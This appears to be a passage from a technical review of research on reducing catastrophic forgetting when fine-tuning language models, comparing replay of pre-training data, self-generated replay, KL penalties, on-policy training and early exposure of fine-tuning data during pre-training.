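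With little target data, fine-tuning ended early and a small pool of pre-training text worked as well as a large one. With a lot of target data, the model went through a small pool many times and began to memorise it, and its loss on other pre-training text ended higher than with a large pool. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments for avoiding repetition, but it concerns repeating the same passages within the replayed text, and the remedy is to replay a wider variety of text rather than to replay less.

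Replaying documents that the model has certainly read before does no harm in itself. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models of 99 million to 6 billion weights that learned English, French and German in turn, from 100 billion tokens of each. The researchers replayed training examples they had stored on disk, so this was close to exact replay. At every size, more replay meant less forgetting. For the 560-million-weight model, the final loss averaged over the three languages was about 3.3 without replay and 3.0 with 50% replay.

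Repeats were rare here too, because at 25% replay each language stage used about 33 billion old tokens from a store of at least 100 billion. The paper concludes that 25% replay was a better use of extra computing power than training a larger model, but that going from 25% to 50% was not.

In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) repeated old passages on a schedule taken from flashcard software. A passage that the model predicts badly returns at the next step. One that it keeps predicting well returns after one step, then after six, and then at intervals that grow, at first by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers compared this with ordinary replay, which picks old passages at random, and used 20% old text in both.

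The models also answered questions written from old and new Wikipedia text, a closer measure of recall than loss. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion weights, answered 50.2% of the old questions correctly before training. After training, it answered 43.0% of them correctly without replay, 46.2% with random replay and 51.6% with scheduled replay.

The same experiment produced the most striking harm from replay in a language model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model's score fell from 77.6% to 38.8% without replay and to 6.8% with random replay. Scheduled replay kept it at 76.7%. Atreya and colleagues suggest that random replay interferes with reasoning, but say they have no direct evidence.

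There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. Each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers trained a chat model on plain text, so it may have kept its arithmetic but stopped giving answers in the expected form. In a parallel test, a smaller model scored 11.7% on four-option multiple-choice questions after training without replay. Guessing would give 25%, which also suggests a problem with the form of the answers. The schedule chose the new passages as well as the old ones, and it could depart from the 20% share when too few passages were due, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of review timing. The smaller model's results with scheduled replay also varied oddly with the share of old text. Its accuracy on old questions was 49.6% at a 20% share, but only about 23% at either 5% or 35%.

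### Effects on the new task

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang of Stanford University found that replay can speed up learning of the new task, even though steps spent on old text are not spent on the target data. They pre-trained models with 150 million weights on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of maths pages, code, or instructions with answers. They kept the total number of training steps fixed, so any steps spent on replay came out of pre-training. To compare replay with a strong baseline, they first chose the best learning rate and number of passes for ordinary fine-tuning.

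They express the gain as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much target data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss. With the best replay fraction, this was 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code. For instructions, 4 million target tokens with replay gave the same loss as about 7.5 million without it.

Code gained the least from replay and tolerated the least of it. C4 contains almost no code, because its makers removed every page with curly braces. Replay therefore seems to help the new task most when the old text has something in common with it. But when Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code data into pre-training, replay during the second stage stopped helping, and some replay fractions raised the loss on code. They conclude that replay helps most when the second stage differs most from the first. Their conclusion fits the results within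 code but not the ranking of the three kinds of data.

Bethune and colleagues had found that replay hardly changes the loss on the target data. This conflicts less with Kotha and Liang's result than it seems to, because Kotha and Liang tried replay fractions from 25% to 87.5%, while Bethune and colleagues tried at most 5%. A small change in loss can also correspond to a large change in data efficiency. By Bethune and colleagues' separate formula for target loss, 1.87 times as many arXiv papers would lower the data-dependent part of the loss by only about 6%.

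Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons for the gain. The loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may reduce the jump or give the model more time to recover from it. Replay may also keep the model from overfitting a small dataset. They illustrate this with linear regression, where mixing in old data greatly reduces the error when the new examples are few and noisy. A direct penalty on large weights works even better than replay there, but the corresponding penalty helped the language models less than replay did, so overfitting may not fully explain the gain.

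They repeated the test with two versions of Llama 3 that have 8 billion weights. One learned to navigate websites from a limited number of human demonstrations. Its accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and mixing in general instruction data raised it by up to 4.5%. The other trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up 0.035% of a large web crawl. Replaying English web text raised its accuracy on Basque reasoning questions by up to 2%. Both tests measure the new skill, so neither shows whether the models kept their old knowledge.

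In an appendix, Kotha and Liang report forgetting in the small models, measured as the loss on C4. Replay clearly reduced it, as did including some of the target data in pre-training. The replayed pages were fresh ones from C4, and Kotha and Liang call the method "distributional replay". Replay therefore involves less of a trade-off than the usual account suggests, since pre-training text can help with both the old material and the new.

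### Replay on demand

A fixed fraction spends the same effort on old text that the model still predicts well as on text that it is losing. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the model's own losses decide how much old text to use, and which. At each step the trainer draws twice as many candidate passages as it needs, half of them old and half new, and gives each one a score:

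- for old text, the current model's loss minus the loss of the original pre-trained model;
- for new text, the current model's loss minus the loss of a specialist, a copy of the model that has trained only on the new data.

The first score measures how much the model has forgotten about a passage, and the second measures how much it still has to learn. The trainer keeps the highest-scoring half of the passages, whether old or new. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so every old passage scores zero and the model trains almost entirely on new text. As it learns the new text and begins to forget the old, the trainer selects more old passages. By the end, old passages made up 19% to 32% of each batch.

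For the main comparisons, the researchers trained models with up to 12 billion weights on about 12 billion tokens of legal or German text. The table below shows the results for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B on legal text. The last column is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

| Replay | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on old text | Drop in test accuracy |
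|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% fixed | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% fixed | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% fixed | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| On demand (21% overall) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

Even 10% replay leaves a good deal of forgetting at this scale, so the 1% rule does not hold. The formula behind the rule also fails here. With Bethune and colleagues' coefficients for court opinions, 12 billion weights and 5 billion tokens of target data, it gives a total rise of less than 0.1 without replay, but the measured rise was 0.55. Bethune and colleagues derived the formula from datasets of at most 30 million tokens. Thede and colleagues also used a peak learning rate about 12 times the one Bethune and colleagues used to fine-tune their largest model, and a higher rate moves the weights further.

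Thede and colleagues emphasise that replay on demand forgot 43% less than 10% fixed replay while learning the legal text equally well. Comparing it with 20% fixed replay is fairer, because the two use nearly the same amount of old text. The advantage is then smaller, with forgetting scores of 0.071 for replay on demand and 0.082 for fixed replay, from one training run each. The method did better on German text, where it forgot about as much as 32% fixed replay but used only 24% old text and learned more German.

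With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the result on German was mixed. Loss rose less with replay on demand than with 17% fixed replay (0.028 against 0.035), but test accuracy fell more (6.1 points against 5.2). Qwen's pre-training data is not public, so the researchers replayed Nvidia's corpus instead, and a rise in loss on that corpus may be a poor measure of what Qwen is forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes another substitute, text that the model generates itself.

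The method concentrated replay where forgetting was worst. When Nemotron learned German, the kinds of old text it would otherwise have forgotten most appeared up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the old data would predict. But in a test with the share of old text held fixed, replaying the most forgotten passages worked about as well as replaying random ones. Forgetting fell substantially only when the method chose from old and new passages together, so that the amount of replay could change during training.

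The main benefit is that a trainer does not have to try several replay fractions to find a good one. The drawbacks are that the current model has to process twice as many passages as it trains on, and someone has to train the specialist first. A small model can select passages for a larger one. When a model with 4 billion weights chose the passages, a model with 35 billion did about as well as it did with 32% fixed replay.

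### Loss compared with test scores

Thede and colleagues report test scores as well as loss, and in their results replay protected the scores less than the loss. When Qwen3.5-9B learned German, 17% fixed replay prevented 92% of the rise in loss on old text but only 52% of the drop in test accuracy. At 65% replay, the loss rose by only 0.007, but the model still scored 2.9 points lower than before. For Nemotron, the replayed text came from its own pre-training data. When it was trained on legal text, 50% replay prevented 96% of the rise in loss and 70% of the drop in accuracy, so the gap is not just a result of using a substitute corpus.

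Thede and colleagues also tried a method without replay, averaging the weights of the original Nemotron with those of the version trained on legal text alone, in a ratio of 60 to 40. The merged model's loss on old text rose by 0.135, slightly more than with 10% replay, but its test accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.7 with 10% replay. Two models with nearly the same loss on old text can therefore differ more than tenfold in how much test accuracy they have lost. The merged model is not better overall, because it learned much less about legal text.

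This matters for the 1% result, which is based only on loss. Bethune and colleagues did not test their models with questions, and at their scale such tests might not have been informative, since Kotha and Liang note that their own small models did no better than chance on them. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* includes a few question sets but describes what happens to factual knowledge in its experiments as "largely opaque".

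Thede and colleagues come closest to measuring retained knowledge, with a group of tests on subjects such as geography, medicine and world religions. When Qwen3.5-9B learned German, replay on demand preserved these scores about as well as fixed replay did, and the remaining losses were larger in reasoning and mathematics. This is some evidence that replay protects knowledge as well as style. But the scores are averages over multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not track individual facts that the model knew at the start.

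## Replay when the original data is not available

Most people who fine-tune a language model cannot replay its pre-training data, because few developers publish it. Nvidia's Nemotron models are a partial exception. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning one of them, Nemotron 3 Super, on a mixture that included two kinds of replay. One was a sample of Nvidia's published post-training data, the examples that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. The other was text that Nemotron 3 Super had generated before the fine-tuning.

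For most other models, only substitutes for the original data are available. Substitutes also help test how replay works. If they preserve a model's knowledge as well as its original documents do, the benefit cannot come from repeating those documents.

### Open web text as a stand-in

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replayed pages from OpenWebText, a public web collection, while fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, in this case fewer than 0.5% as many as the original. They trained separately on each of five tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with 1,000 examples per task.

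Riemer and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on six general tests. The tests include MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and others on common sense, coding, truthfulness and instruction following. Without any protection against forgetting, the models lost 15.4 points on average. The largest model lost the most, falling from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the smallest model's score before training. Bethune and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models forget less. One possible reason for the difference is that Riemer and colleagues chose a learning rate on the 3-billion-weight model and used it for every size.

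They tried two remedies, separately and together. One was to add web passages to the training data. The other was to penalize the KL divergence between the new model and the original, which measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. The table shows averages over the four model sizes. The last column is the improvement on the new task, measured by how closely the model's answers match reference answers on a 100-point scale.

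| Web passages per new example | Penalty weight | Points lost on general tests | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Adding one web passage per example prevented about two thirds of the forgetting, with almost no loss in performance on the new task. This is far more replay than the 1% that was enough in Bethune and colleagues' experiments. Adding more passages helped little, as the models still lost 4.6 points with three per example and 4.9 with seven.

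The fourth row is the most relevant to the question of repetition. Its method uses no old text or substitute for it, since the penalty compares the two models only on the new task's inputs, yet it prevented over 90% of the forgetting. It also reduced the gain on the new task by about a quarter. A weaker penalty combined with web text gave a better balance between retaining old knowledge and learning the new task.

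Riemer and colleagues report only the average of the six tests, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from forgotten facts. A model that had stopped following instructions or writing working code would also lose many points.

### Text that the model writes itself

A language model can generate text like the text it learned from, so it can supply its own replay data. Riemer and colleagues tried this but found the generated text too uniform to help much. Martin Marek and colleagues had much more success in *Forgetting in Language Models*.

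They give the model no prompt except the token that marks the start of a document, then randomly sample each next token from the model's own probabilities. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, generated text that included the title of a clinical trial, an article about Cinderella and some Python code. It could still produce text resembling a pre-training corpus, even though Meta had since trained it to answer users. Prompting it with questions would have required choosing which ones to ask, and any list covers only part of what the model learned.

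There are two ways to train on the generated text. Ordinary next-token training uses whichever word the original model happened to generate. If that model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.9 after "Milan is a city in", about one sample in ten trains the fine-tuned model towards some other word. The second method penalises the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's probabilities and the original ones, which compares the full set at every position. On the original model's own text, both methods have the same effect on average, but the second is less noisy.

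On text that the original model didn't generate, ordinary training and the KL penalty differ by more than noise. If a web page continues with "northern", ordinary training makes "northern" more likely, whatever the original model predicted. The KL penalty uses the page only as context for comparing the two models' predictions, and pulls the new model's probability for "Italy" back towards the original model's 0.9.

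Marek and colleagues tested this by teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. They measured forgetting on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not published Llama's pre-training corpus, so the researchers instead replayed pre-training text from OLMo 3, an open model. With the KL penalty, replaying either the OLMo 3 text or the self-generated text prevented almost all of the forgetting. With ordinary training, replaying the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model was learning a second new kind of text on top of Verilog.

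That last result seems to conflict with Riemer and colleagues' success with ordinary training on web pages. Two differences might explain this, though neither explanation has direct support. Their runs were much shorter, with 1,000 examples per task, which would have left the model less time to adapt to the substitute corpus. They also started from much larger losses, on tests that included writing answers and code.

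Marek and colleagues compared self-generated text with the real corpus in a smaller experiment. They pre-trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With the KL penalty, real and self-generated text limited forgetting equally well, and ordinary training on either was only slightly worse. LoRA without replay learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They measured forgetting by pre-training loss rather than recall of facts.

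### Capacity and learning rate

Self-generated replay stops working well when the model has no capacity left for new material. A language model can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights can store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pre-trained models of this size on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish with the KL penalty. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Strengthening the penalty protected its English but kept it from reaching the target loss on Spanish.

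Longer pre-training made a model of fixed size harder to fine-tune without forgetting. Among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay affected forgetting more than size did. Most of these models were tiny. Developers train commercial models on about 20 to 60,000 tokens per weight, so the problem could affect small models trained for a very long time.

Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, up to a point, but halving it roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on Spanish. Replay allowed faster training at a high rate without the forgetting that such a rate normally causes. A high rate in pre-training reduced later forgetting too.

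### Replaying an assistant's answers

Chat models can lose habits as well as knowledge during fine-tuning. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) separated the two by teaching new facts to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each: SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini. The facts came from technical documents on energy and engineering, or from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Each domain had 9,600 training questions with short answers and 512 reworded test questions.

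After ordinary fine-tuning, scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require written answers, covering instructions, mathematics, reasoning and code. The score fell by only 0.4 points on MMLU, where the researchers compared the probabilities of the four options, so the model did not have to write anything. The models had picked up the short style of their training answers. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote 155 words before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it wrote a single eight-word sentence that included a capital, despite the instruction. It had presumably not lost its knowledge of how to write a letter.

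InstructReplay first has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the new model's probabilities close to the original's at every token of those answers. Replay reduced the drop in scores on the five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, averaged over the three models and two domains. The models learned the new facts as well as they did without replay, gaining 15.5 points on the test questions compared with 15.2.

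Shi and colleagues compared the method with seven others, including LoRA and several ways of rewriting the training answers. None had as good a balance of learning and forgetting in any of the six combinations of model and domain. They also varied what they replayed:

| What the model replays | Average decline, five tests | Change in instruction following | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 | −44.9 | −0.4 |
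| The new domain answers, with KL penalty | 20.6 | −43.3 | +0.1 |
| Its own unprompted text, with KL penalty | 9.2 | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Other writers' answers to general instructions | 7.5 | −7.4 | −5.3 |
| Its own answers, ordinary training | 3.1 | −4.0 | −0.9 |
| Its own answers, with KL penalty | 2.4 | −2.6 | −1.3 |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same instructions and training method, and differ only in who wrote the answers. Other writers' answers led to more than twice as much forgetting. Much of the difference came from SmolLM3, which lost 18.2 and 12.3 points on MMLU in the two domains. The model also copied odd formatting from those answers, but that alone does not explain the lower scores.

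Unprompted text protected Llama well in Marek and colleagues' Verilog test, but in Shi and colleagues' tests the model still forgot a good deal. The two results are compatible because Marek and colleagues tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while Shi and colleagues found most of the damage in written answers. Unprompted text looks like web pages, so it provides little training in how to respond as an assistant.

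The MMLU scores in the last column give little reason to think that InstructReplay preserves facts, though it did preserve behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly lowered the score, so there was little loss to prevent. The score fell by about a point when the models replayed their own unprompted text or their own answers to general instructions, and by 5.3 points when they replayed other writers' answers. The general tests also resemble the replayed instructions, which included mathematics, code and instruction following, so the results don't show whether abilities missing from the replay data would survive.

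In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) had the model write the instructions too. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote three answers each to every request and scored all nine. The highest-scoring answer went into the replay data. The final mixture was 83% replay data and 17% medical questions.

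Averaged over four tests of expert knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, the original model scored 39.00 and the model fine-tuned with synthetic replay data scored 39.21. When each of eight public instruction datasets replaced the synthetic data, the scores ranged from 35.91 to 38.81. But GPT-4 and Qwen had helped to write and choose the synthetic answers. When Llama alone wrote a single answer to each request, the score was 38.81, the same as with the best public dataset. There was no run without replay, so the experiment does not show how much forgetting any of these datasets prevented. It does suggest that a poor choice of replay data can hurt performance, since one public dataset lowered the score on hard mathematics problems from 23.3 to 15.4.

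### Why a model's own outputs do less damage

The replay methods above add old or general material to the new training data. Another approach is to have the model write its own answers for the new task. Researchers call this data on-policy when the current version of the model produces it. Reinforcement learning uses such data, and training makes the model's successful answers more likely.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with different settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored nearly as well as before on six general tests, while the others scored much worse.

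Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.3 on wrong answers. If training samples from the model and keeps only correct answers, the new target is 0.86 for the first and 0.14 for the second. The KL divergence of this target from the old model is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. A model that copied a dataset written by someone else, in which the second answer was always used, would also always be right, but its divergence would be log(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

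Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small image network that had learned to recognise clothes and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They then trained the network further on the digits alone. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. The choice of labels mattered more than the algorithm, since ordinary fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

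In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, in Llama and Qwen models trained on instructions, MMLU questions or arithmetic puzzles. The link may have been weaker because they pooled tasks whose divergences differed by a factor of ten or more. But even within a task, less divergence did not always mean less forgetting. A Llama model with 1 billion weights diverged less when it trained on its own MMLU answers than on a larger model's, but it lost 34.6 points on other tests instead of 28.9.

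The model generated those answers before training. Generating them once was not enough, because the model moves away from these fixed answers as it trains. Khan, Liu and colleagues, in *TMS*, also attribute forgetting to this growing gap. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass over the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Reinforcement learning, which generates new answers at every step, worked best. With Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU questions, it raised the score by 14.6 points without any loss on the other tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised the score by 11.1 points but lost 38.5 points on the other tests.

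Most of this benefit remained when Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty that reinforcement learning often includes. They also simulated the two methods with bell curves, much as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan did in their theory. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting only if the model began with separate curves for old and new behaviour. With a single curve, it caused slightly more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

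InstructReplay also generates its answers only once, and it works. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model's stored answers to the new task moved it away from its old behaviour. In InstructReplay, that change comes from other data, and the stored answers to general instructions keep the model close to its old behaviour. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, found that text the original model generated without a prompt reduced forgetting, while its answers to the fine-tuning prompts worked poorly. They attribute the poor result to the model receiving two different targets for the same prompt.

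On-policy data does not always prevent forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that a form of on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better-informed predictions, sped up learning of a new domain but still caused forgetting. Reinforcement learning is also limited for teaching new facts, because it can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. A model that has never encountered Bergadena will hardly ever produce the answer that it is in Greece, so that answer has to come from outside the model. The model can still reword the answer before training on it. When Shi and colleagues had the original models do this, the average decline was 11.5 points instead of 28.1, though the models learned somewhat fewer facts.

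### Repeated content or a signal to stay put

A model can retain what it knows without the original documents. In Marek and colleagues' direct comparison, self-generated text did as well as the real corpus, and for Llama a different model's corpus did as well as self-generated text, provided the training target was the original model's predictions. Riemer and colleagues' penalty prevented most forgetting without any replayed text.

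The signal does have to act on the behaviour that needs protecting. Shi and colleagues' penalty on answers in the new domain left most of the forgetting in place, unlike a similar penalty used by Riemer and colleagues. Shi and colleagues' penalty probably had a weaker effect, since it reduced what the models learned by only 8%, compared with more than a quarter for the other. But a stronger penalty would have directly hindered learning the new facts, because it acts on the answers that have to change. Applying the penalty to general instructions instead avoided that conflict.

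It is less clear that a model can retain facts without seeing them repeated. Self-generated text and open web pages both restate many common facts, so only a test of facts missing from the replay data could settle the question, and none of these experiments tracked such facts individually. The closest they came was multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments the MMLU score had barely fallen before they added replay.

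## Adding fine-tuning data to pre-training

Replay repeats pre-training data during fine-tuning. A developer can also do the reverse and include some of the fine-tuning data in the pre-training corpus. Researchers usually can't tell how much of the fine-tuning data a released model was already trained on. If they pre-train the models themselves, they can vary only this amount and attribute any difference in forgetting to it.

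### Early exposure to a later skill

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. They first pre-trained each model on the web collection C4. They then fine-tuned it on a smaller dataset, either MusicPile, which is text about music, or FLAN, a set of instructions with answers. Finally, they fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry, which made it forget part of what it had learned in the second stage. Most models had 135 million weights and were pre-trained on about 10 billion tokens. Larger ones had 1 billion weights and were pre-trained on 20 billion tokens.

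The researchers varied how much of the second-stage data they mixed into pre-training, from none to all. They never included any of it more than once, so even 300 million tokens of music text made up only about 3% of a small model's pre-training data.

In one test, the second stage continued until the loss on unseen music text stopped falling. All the models then had nearly the same loss on music, regardless of their early exposure to it. The benefit of early exposure appeared only after training on 200 million tokens of chemistry, when the models with more of it had forgotten less about music. *Front-Loading Reasoning* also reports that some benefits of high-quality pre-training data appeared only after fine-tuning.

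The exposed models had processed the music data one extra time, so this test doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity. Feng and colleagues ran another in which every model processed the music data once, partly in pre-training and partly in the second stage. Moving more of it into pre-training made the loss on music worse right after the second stage but better after the chemistry training, so the earlier loss was a poor guide to which model would do better later. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, although they also describe retention as improving consistently as the early share grows. Either way, saving all the music data for the second stage was not the best way to retain it.

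Early exposure also helped the models keep what they had learned from general text. When the researchers tried many learning rates and batch sizes in the small models, early exposure improved the trade-off between the losses on C4, the second-stage data and the third-stage data in all four combinations of datasets. The larger models gave similar results for music and for Tulu 3, a recent collection of instruction data. With FLAN, early exposure did not noticeably help the larger models retain the instruction data while learning the next task, but it did improve the trade-off between the losses on FLAN and C4.

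Replaying some C4 text in the second stage improved retention further in the small models but added little in the large ones. Feng and colleagues connect this to the finding in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay matters less after early exposure. But replay also barely improved retention of the music data in large models without early exposure, so early exposure can't fully explain the result.

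The paper explains the benefit of early exposure with a two-layer linear network. Some of the network's features are useful for every kind of text, and others only for music. The network learns the strongest features first, and a feature that is still at zero after pre-training remains at zero. Without music in pre-training, the network can fit the music data only by changing shared features, which the later chemistry training also changes. If pre-training includes music, the network can use music-only features, which the chemistry training does not change.

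The formal version of this argument makes two assumptions that can't both be true. The first is that, in the music data, the music-only features are less than half as strong as the shared features that have to change. The second is that, in the mixed pre-training data, the music-only features are stronger than those shared features. These assumptions conflict because any music text in the mixture strengthens the shared features more. The theory therefore offers a plausible mechanism but does not prove that early exposure works this way.

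### Familiar examples in a released model

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers published both the pre-trained model and a version fine-tuned on Tulu 3. The researchers trained the fine-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 Tulu 3 examples. They used the pre-trained model's loss on each example's response as a stand-in for familiarity.

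The model forgot less on examples where that original loss was lower. To check whether this only reflected differences in how well the fine-tuned model predicted the examples before the chemistry training, the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar examples on which it had the same loss at that point. The model still forgot only about a quarter as much on the familiar ones. The pattern also held within individual sources of the Tulu 3 data.

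This evidence is correlational, because nobody varied what OLMo-2 had processed in pre-training. A low loss may mean that the corpus contained similar material, or just that a response is formulaic and easy to predict. Also, examples matched on their loss after the first fine-tuning can differ in how much they improved during it. For example, suppose two examples both end at a loss of 1.0, but one started at 1.1 and the other at 2.0. If the chemistry training undoes a quarter of each improvement, the losses rise by 0.025 and 0.25. The unfamiliar example's loss rises ten times as much because the model learned more of it recently. That would fit the idea that late learning is fragile, but it would not show that early exposure protected the familiar example.

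### Repeating specialist data throughout pre-training

Another group of researchers tested much heavier repetition, using a method they call specialised pre-training. They pre-trained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly from Dolma, an open general corpus. Between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens came from a specialist dataset on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each dataset had about 300 million tokens, so at 5% the model processed it about 33 times, and nearly 50 times in longer runs. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the same specialist dataset until its loss on unseen specialist text stopped improving.

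The best mixtures lowered the final loss by 2.0% on music, 1.5% on proofs and 0.8% on chemistry, compared with ordinary pre-training followed by the same fine-tuning. These reductions are small, but ordinary pre-training needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many tokens to match them. On proofs, the model did better than a larger, 3-billion-weight model that had no specialist data in pre-training. Early exposure also raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory, compared with a model of the same size without it.

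General knowledge, measured by loss on Dolma, also held up better. Models pre-trained with up to 5% specialist data had nearly the same Dolma loss before fine-tuning as models with none, and a lower loss afterward. The researchers argue that these models already predicted the specialist text fairly well, so fine-tuning had to change them less. At 10%, however, the specialist data noticeably raised Dolma loss during pre-training.

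The models with early exposure also overfitted less. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss on unseen specialist text began to rise after about five passes. A model trained on the music data 33 times during pre-training still overfitted less in fine-tuning than one pre-trained without it. In pre-training, general text surrounds each repeated passage, which seems to reduce memorisation. Replaying 10% or 20% general text during fine-tuning slowed overfitting but did not match the benefit of early exposure.

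These comparisons do not hold the total number of passes constant, so they show the effect of timing less cleanly than Feng and colleagues' one-pass test. However, stopping fine-tuning at the best point rules out the possibility that the ordinary models just needed more passes at the end.

In a translation experiment, the researchers varied how much the pre-training data had in common with the fine-tuning task. They pre-trained small models on English and Japanese text, with the Japanese share ranging from 10% to zero, and fine-tuned them on English sentences paired with Japanese translations. For some models, they also included a portion of these pairs in pre-training. Early exposure to the pairs lowered the final translation loss by about 2% when the Japanese share was 10%, and by about 5% when it was 0.1%. The gain levelled off below that. Early exposure therefore helped most when the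 rest of the corpus had little in common with the task. The experiment measured only translation, not how well the models retained English or Japanese.

### When repetition becomes excessive

The best share of specialist data fell as pre-training got longer. For music, 10% gave the lowest loss in runs of less than 30 billion tokens, which made up to about 10 passes over the music data. In longer runs 5% was better, and beyond about 240 billion tokens 2% was best. At 240 billion tokens, a 2% share means 16 passes over the music data, while a 5% share means 40.

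The researchers describe this with an overfitting law. For a given share of specialist data, the loss on unseen specialist text after T tokens of pre-training is

C + A·T^(−a) + G·T^g.

The first two terms are the loss on the specialist training text, which falls towards C. The last is the gap between training and unseen text, which grows as the model memorises the repeated passages. The exponent g is below 1, so the gap grows more and more slowly. Setting the slope to zero gives the length at which the loss is lowest:

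T = (a·A / (g·G))^(1/(a + g)).

A larger share of specialist data makes the gap grow faster, so the lowest point comes sooner. After fitting the law to runs with shares of up to 5%, the researchers correctly predicted that a run with a 10% share would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes.

With only 30 million tokens of music, adding the data at 1% during the last 20 billion tokens of pre-training worked better than including it from the start. This late schedule and a 0.1% share over the full 200 billion tokens both make about seven passes over the data, so the number of passes alone does not explain the difference. With 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even on the late schedule.

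Other experiments also found that general text makes repetition safer, but they differ on how much repetition is useful. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed scarce data, such as German text, with plentiful English text in more than 2,000 training runs. The best number of passes over the scarce data was as high as 15 to 20. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found lower optimums of 5 to 6 passes for mathematics and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia. Their repeated data made up a larger share of training, which might explain the difference, but the optimum hardly changed across the dataset sizes they tried.

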